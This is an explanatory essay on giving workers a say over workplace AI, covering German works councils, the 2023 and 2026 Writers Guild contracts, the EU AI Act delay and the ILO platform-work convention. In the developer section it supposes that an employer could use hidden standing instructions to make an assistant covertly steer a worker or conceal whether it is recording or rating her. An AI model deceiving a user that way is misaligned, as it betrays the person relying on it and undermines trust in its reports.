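Whatever her colleague does, she is $16 better off handing over the copy. Her colleague is in the same position, so both end up with $500, although both would have preferred the $540 they started with. They could keep the writing if they got the firm to stop paying by the number of campaigns, but neither can do that through her own settings. If writing were worth more than about $56 to each of them, they would keep it even under the current pay scheme, so settings protect the people who care most about a task but not those who care moderately.

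Consultation lets workers raise problems like this together, but the employer still decides. *Worker-centred technology*, published in November 2026 by the Welsh arm of Britain's Trades Union Congress, describes a one-day workshop with more than 20 union representatives and officials. They wanted systems that workers can trust and help to govern, that maintain skills and that stay under human oversight. Philippa Collins and Sandy Gould, who ran the workshop, suggest piloting such technology in a receptive sector in Wales, but the workshop has not yet led to changes in any workplace.

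Partnership on AI describes a more practical arrangement at a data annotation company in sub-Saharan Africa. The company asked some annotators to test its new software and comment on it while they did their ordinary work. To give them time to think about improvements, it excused them from the strict targets that applied to colleagues on client projects, but they could still earn bonuses for speed and accuracy.

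### Codetermination in Germany

German workers have a stronger right, called codetermination, which means an employer needs their representatives' agreement to certain decisions. Employees in a private workplace with at least five staff can elect a works council, which represents everyone there, including people who aren't in a union. The Works Constitution Act requires the council's agreement before an employer introduces technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read "designed to" as "capable of", so the rule covers most software that records who did what. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. Since 2021, a council that has to assess AI can bring in an expert at the employer's expense without first proving that it needs one.

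A works council at the specialist's firm could therefore hold up the campaign assistant until her employer agreed, for example, that managers would see only team totals and never use the logs to rate anyone. But the right depends on monitoring, so a council can't use it to reject a tool that records nothing about its users just because the tool takes over writing the copy. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the company could not see what they did there.

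Councils have less power over automation itself. In firms with more than 20 employees, management must negotiate with the council over fundamental changes in how people work. The council can force the firm to compensate workers who lose out, through what German law calls a social plan, but it can't prevent the change. In practice, it can use its stronger right over the software's logs to bargain, agreeing to them in return for training or a promise about jobs.

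Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer reviewed research on codetermination in 2022 and found zero or small positive effects on workers and firms. One of their explanations is that codetermination laws give workers little real authority, which fits the limits on German councils' power over automation. Only around one in ten eligible German workplaces has a council, although these include most of the large ones.

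### What the screenwriters agreed

American film and television writers have bargained over the use of AI in their work. In 2023 their union, the Writers Guild of America, ended a 148-day strike with an agreement that covered AI as well as pay, streaming and health contributions (DLA Piper, 2023). The agreement lets studios use AI but restricts what they can gain from it, so the headline *A.I. Banned*, under which Showbiz411 reposted the guild's summary, is wrong.

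Its central rule is that AI is not a writer. Text produced by a model therefore doesn't count as literary material, the category on which writers' pay and credits depend. A studio can't require a writer to use AI, and must tell her if it gives her material that AI produced. A writer may use AI if the studio consents and she follows its policies. The studio may also generate a script with AI and hire someone to make it usable.

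That last permission would undo much of the rest if an AI-generated draft were treated like a person's, because rewriting a script usually pays less than writing one. The Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) sets a minimum of $57,500 for a "page-one rewrite" of a high-budget film, in which the writer replaces all or nearly all of an assigned screenplay. Under the AI rules, a generated script doesn't count as assigned material when the studio calculates the writer's pay, so she earns at least what she would have earned for writing from scratch. The generated draft can't reduce her credit either. The studio can still use AI to try out ideas.

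The guild enforces the agreement by sending the company a written grievance and, if that fails, taking the claim to an outside arbitrator from an agreed list. The 2026 contract added five names to the Los Angeles list and lets either side serve notices by email. Some clauses can't be arbitrated, including a new rule that studios must tell producers who may request rewrites. The bigger weakness is that AI use can be hard to detect. If a producer gets a plot from a chatbot and passes it on in conversation as his own idea, a writer has little to base a grievance on, even if she suspects it.

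The first agreement expired on 1 May 2026, but the two sides had signed its successor by 4 April, without another strike. Members approved it by 4,282 votes to 456, according to Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). Health insurance was a key focus. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* estimates that the deal will bring the health fund at least $321 million more over its term, and explains that a shrinking industry had left fewer jobs. On AI, the writers kept everything they had won in 2023 and gained one new right. A company that licenses their work to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild in writing. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but it can't veto the licence and the company doesn't have to pay.

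It is hard to say how many jobs the AI rules have saved, because nobody can observe the same studios without them. The rules also don't stop a studio from making fewer programmes. Staffing rules protect jobs more directly, because the required number of writers stays the same even if AI models improve. Carpenter reports in *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers’ new WGA contract* that the 2023 agreement set minimum staff numbers for writers' rooms. The 2026 contract requires more pay-television and streaming series to keep two writers on during production, in addition to the lead writer who runs the show.

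The 2026 agreement runs until May 2030, but both sides wrote its AI rules for systems that still needed a writer to make a script worth filming. If that stops being true in 2028, a rule on what to pay writers for fixing a draft will protect only those whom studios still hire to do it.

### What the law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, employers "shall inform workers' representatives and the affected workers" before using a high-risk AI system at work (text reproduced by SpringLex, 2024). This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that summer postponed it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for this group of high-risk systems, which includes those used in employment. The delay was partly because standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies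 need to comply. By October 2026 they had published one standard.

High-risk systems at work are mainly those that help employers hire, monitor, evaluate or dismiss people. The law firm Freshfields notes that employers have no such duty to inform workers about lower-risk systems, and that it isn't entirely clear whether the Act creates a separate duty or only refers to existing ones. A tool that writes advertisements would probably not count as high-risk. If so, the Act would require the specialist's firm to inform her if it planned to use software to score her work, but not if it planned to use software to write the advertisements in her place.

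Other European rules come closer to her case. Shaping Tomorrow's *Europe Deferred Its Workplace-AI Rules to 2027* (2026) stresses that national laws and collective agreements already oblige many employers to consult workers, whatever happens to the AI Act. It also claims that the Act itself requires consultation, but the relevant article of the Act only requires employers to inform workers. A 2002 EU directive does require employers to consult, with a view to reaching agreement, on decisions likely to change substantially how work is organised. Depending on the country, it applies to firms with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20. Handing the copy to AI could well count as such a change, but the employer may go ahead without agreement after consulting.

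The newest international rules cover people who find work through apps. On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted a convention on platform work. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty to set binding standards for such work. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, reports that it passed by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. He assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, so some of his readings of the text are also what the unions hoped for.

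Platforms must tell workers, before they start, about any automated systems that monitor or evaluate them or generate decisions about their work. They must also explain how far these systems affect working conditions and access to work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of significant decisions that harm them, and for a review if the platform withholds their pay or closes their account. These rules also cover self-employed workers. Suppose the specialist takes freelance jobs through a platform and its ranking stops showing her to clients. She could ask for an explanation, but her right to a review is less certain, because the clause on reviews covers suspension and doesn't mention ranking. De Stefano argues that "suspension" elsewhere in the convention can include this kind of hidden demotion.

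De Stefano also thinks that a review has to involve a person who can reverse the decision, although the convention asks only for "appropriate human involvement". The convention requires "responsible use" of automated systems, which he takes to mean that platforms must build labour rights into a system from the start. The draft he prepared for the unions set out detailed procedures for consultation, bargaining and impact assessment. The adopted clause is much shorter, and the employers' and workers' spokespersons settled its wording in private. The convention will bind a country only after that country ratifies it and puts it into national law (Garcia, 2026, *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*).

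Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* argues that workers need explanation and review wherever an automated system shapes their pay or access to work, not only on platforms. That is a good argument for extending these rights to ordinary employees, but the specialist would still have no say over the copy. The AI Act's employment rules, the convention and the monitoring rule in German law all deal mainly with AI that manages people, and much less with AI that takes over their tasks.

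### Objections to giving workers a say

Workers who have a say in automation may use it to protect themselves in ways that harm others. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and won a six-year contract that rules out fully automated terminals. Neither the companies that ship goods through those ports nor their customers had a vote. The specialist's team could likewise block a tool that would let two outsiders join the firm.

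One reply is that giving workers a say doesn't give them a veto. Employers already have reasons to consider customers, who can take their business elsewhere, and newcomers, who may cost less to hire. Without a say, current staff are often the only affected group whose interests nobody in the negotiation has a reason to consider. This reply fails when employers and staff both gain by keeping competition out, for example in a profession that licenses its own members. Another remedy is to compensate workers instead of letting them block the tool. Under a German social plan, the firm can automate, customers and newcomers benefit, and the people who lose out receive money. This seems the fairest general rule for tasks whose automation helps many outsiders, though money won't replace the writing for a specialist who cared about doing it.

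Workers also disagree with one another. Partnership on AI found that AI had made work less intellectually challenging at all the sites it studied, which many workers welcomed and many others regretted. A collective agreement can override a minority as easily as a manager can. For example, the writers' 2026 agreement keeps their health fund solvent by raising the earnings members need to qualify for coverage to $53,773 from July 2027. The threshold would otherwise have been about $48,900, so a member earning $50,000 a year will no longer qualify on that year's pay. Union members did get to vote on the agreement, though, and few workers get a vote on their employer's choice of software.

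Collective rules can leave room for such differences if they cover working conditions and let individuals choose which tasks to automate. In the bonus example, the two specialists need a rule that stops the bonus from depending on the number of campaigns, not one that makes everyone write her own copy. One can then write her own copy while the other uses AI drafts. Monitoring and quotas affect the whole team, so the team should negotiate them together. Each person can usually decide for herself whether to automate a single stage of her own campaign.

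Consultation can also be for show, and probably is if the firm asks staff for their views after signing the contract with the vendor, shows them a single option, or can't name anything that changed as a result. The annotators had working software to criticise and time to do it, and the newspaper workers in UTOPIA had cardboard mock-ups. Giving representatives the power to withhold agreement helps more than good will. A German employer has a reason to listen to the works council about monitoring software because it can't lawfully switch the software on without an agreement or a ruling.

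The same power can delay useful tools. If the University of Wisconsin had spent six months negotiating over its AI scribe, its clinicians would have had six more months of paperwork and exhaustion. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found in 2019 that German workplaces with a works council had, on average, less digital technology than comparable ones without. But where many employees did physically demanding work, workplaces with a council had more. These are correlations, but they suggest that councils favour some machines over others, as one would expect if they represent their members reasonably well. A firm can reduce the delay by consulting while it tests a tool and agreeing in advance when the test will end.

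### What a developer can do from a distance

Some of these decisions belong to the developer, who has never met the specialist. The developer can design the assistant to record no individual scores, so that no manager is tempted to use them. The developer can also give a firm's staff representatives a trial version before the sale, with a plain list of what the software logs and who can see those records. The list would also help employers meet their duties to inform workers.

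Developers can also decide what happens when the employer's instructions conflict with the worker's interests. Many commercial AI systems follow standing instructions that the deployer writes and the user can't see. An employer could use these instructions to make the assistant always produce a finished draft, or to steer the specialist away from the client's preferred angle without telling her. A developer can't object to every such instruction, since firms have legitimate reasons to standardise their work. But it could guarantee that the assistant will never deceive the specialist about whether it is recording her work or rating her, or whether her employer has switched off a setting.

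Recording failures is also the developer's job. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages. The driver has no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that those who design, make and deploy such systems should be accountable, not the workers who use them. A developer can support this by having the system log what it detected and why it acted. But the log protects the driver only if the employer must hand it over after an accident, which the developer can't ensure.

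The developer also has no control over staffing, quotas, pay, or what happens to people whose work the software automates. It can put conditions on these in its contracts, but a firm that dislikes the conditions can buy from a competitor, and the developer would struggle to check whether customers were keeping them. The employer can decide all of these. Without new software, it could guarantee the specialist's job for two years, keep 20 hours for each campaign, and let the team refuse a feature after a trial.

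The law is needed mainly where workers can't get such terms for themselves. Hollywood's writers could hold up productions for 148 days, and their agreement covers the major studios, so a studio that signs it doesn't lose much to its main rivals. A marketing team of five can't threaten its employer in the same way, especially once an AI assistant can produce a usable campaign during a strike. The team would have some of the influence the writers had to strike for if it had a legal right to be consulted before the firm buys the software, and if an outside body settled disputes about monitoring and compensation.
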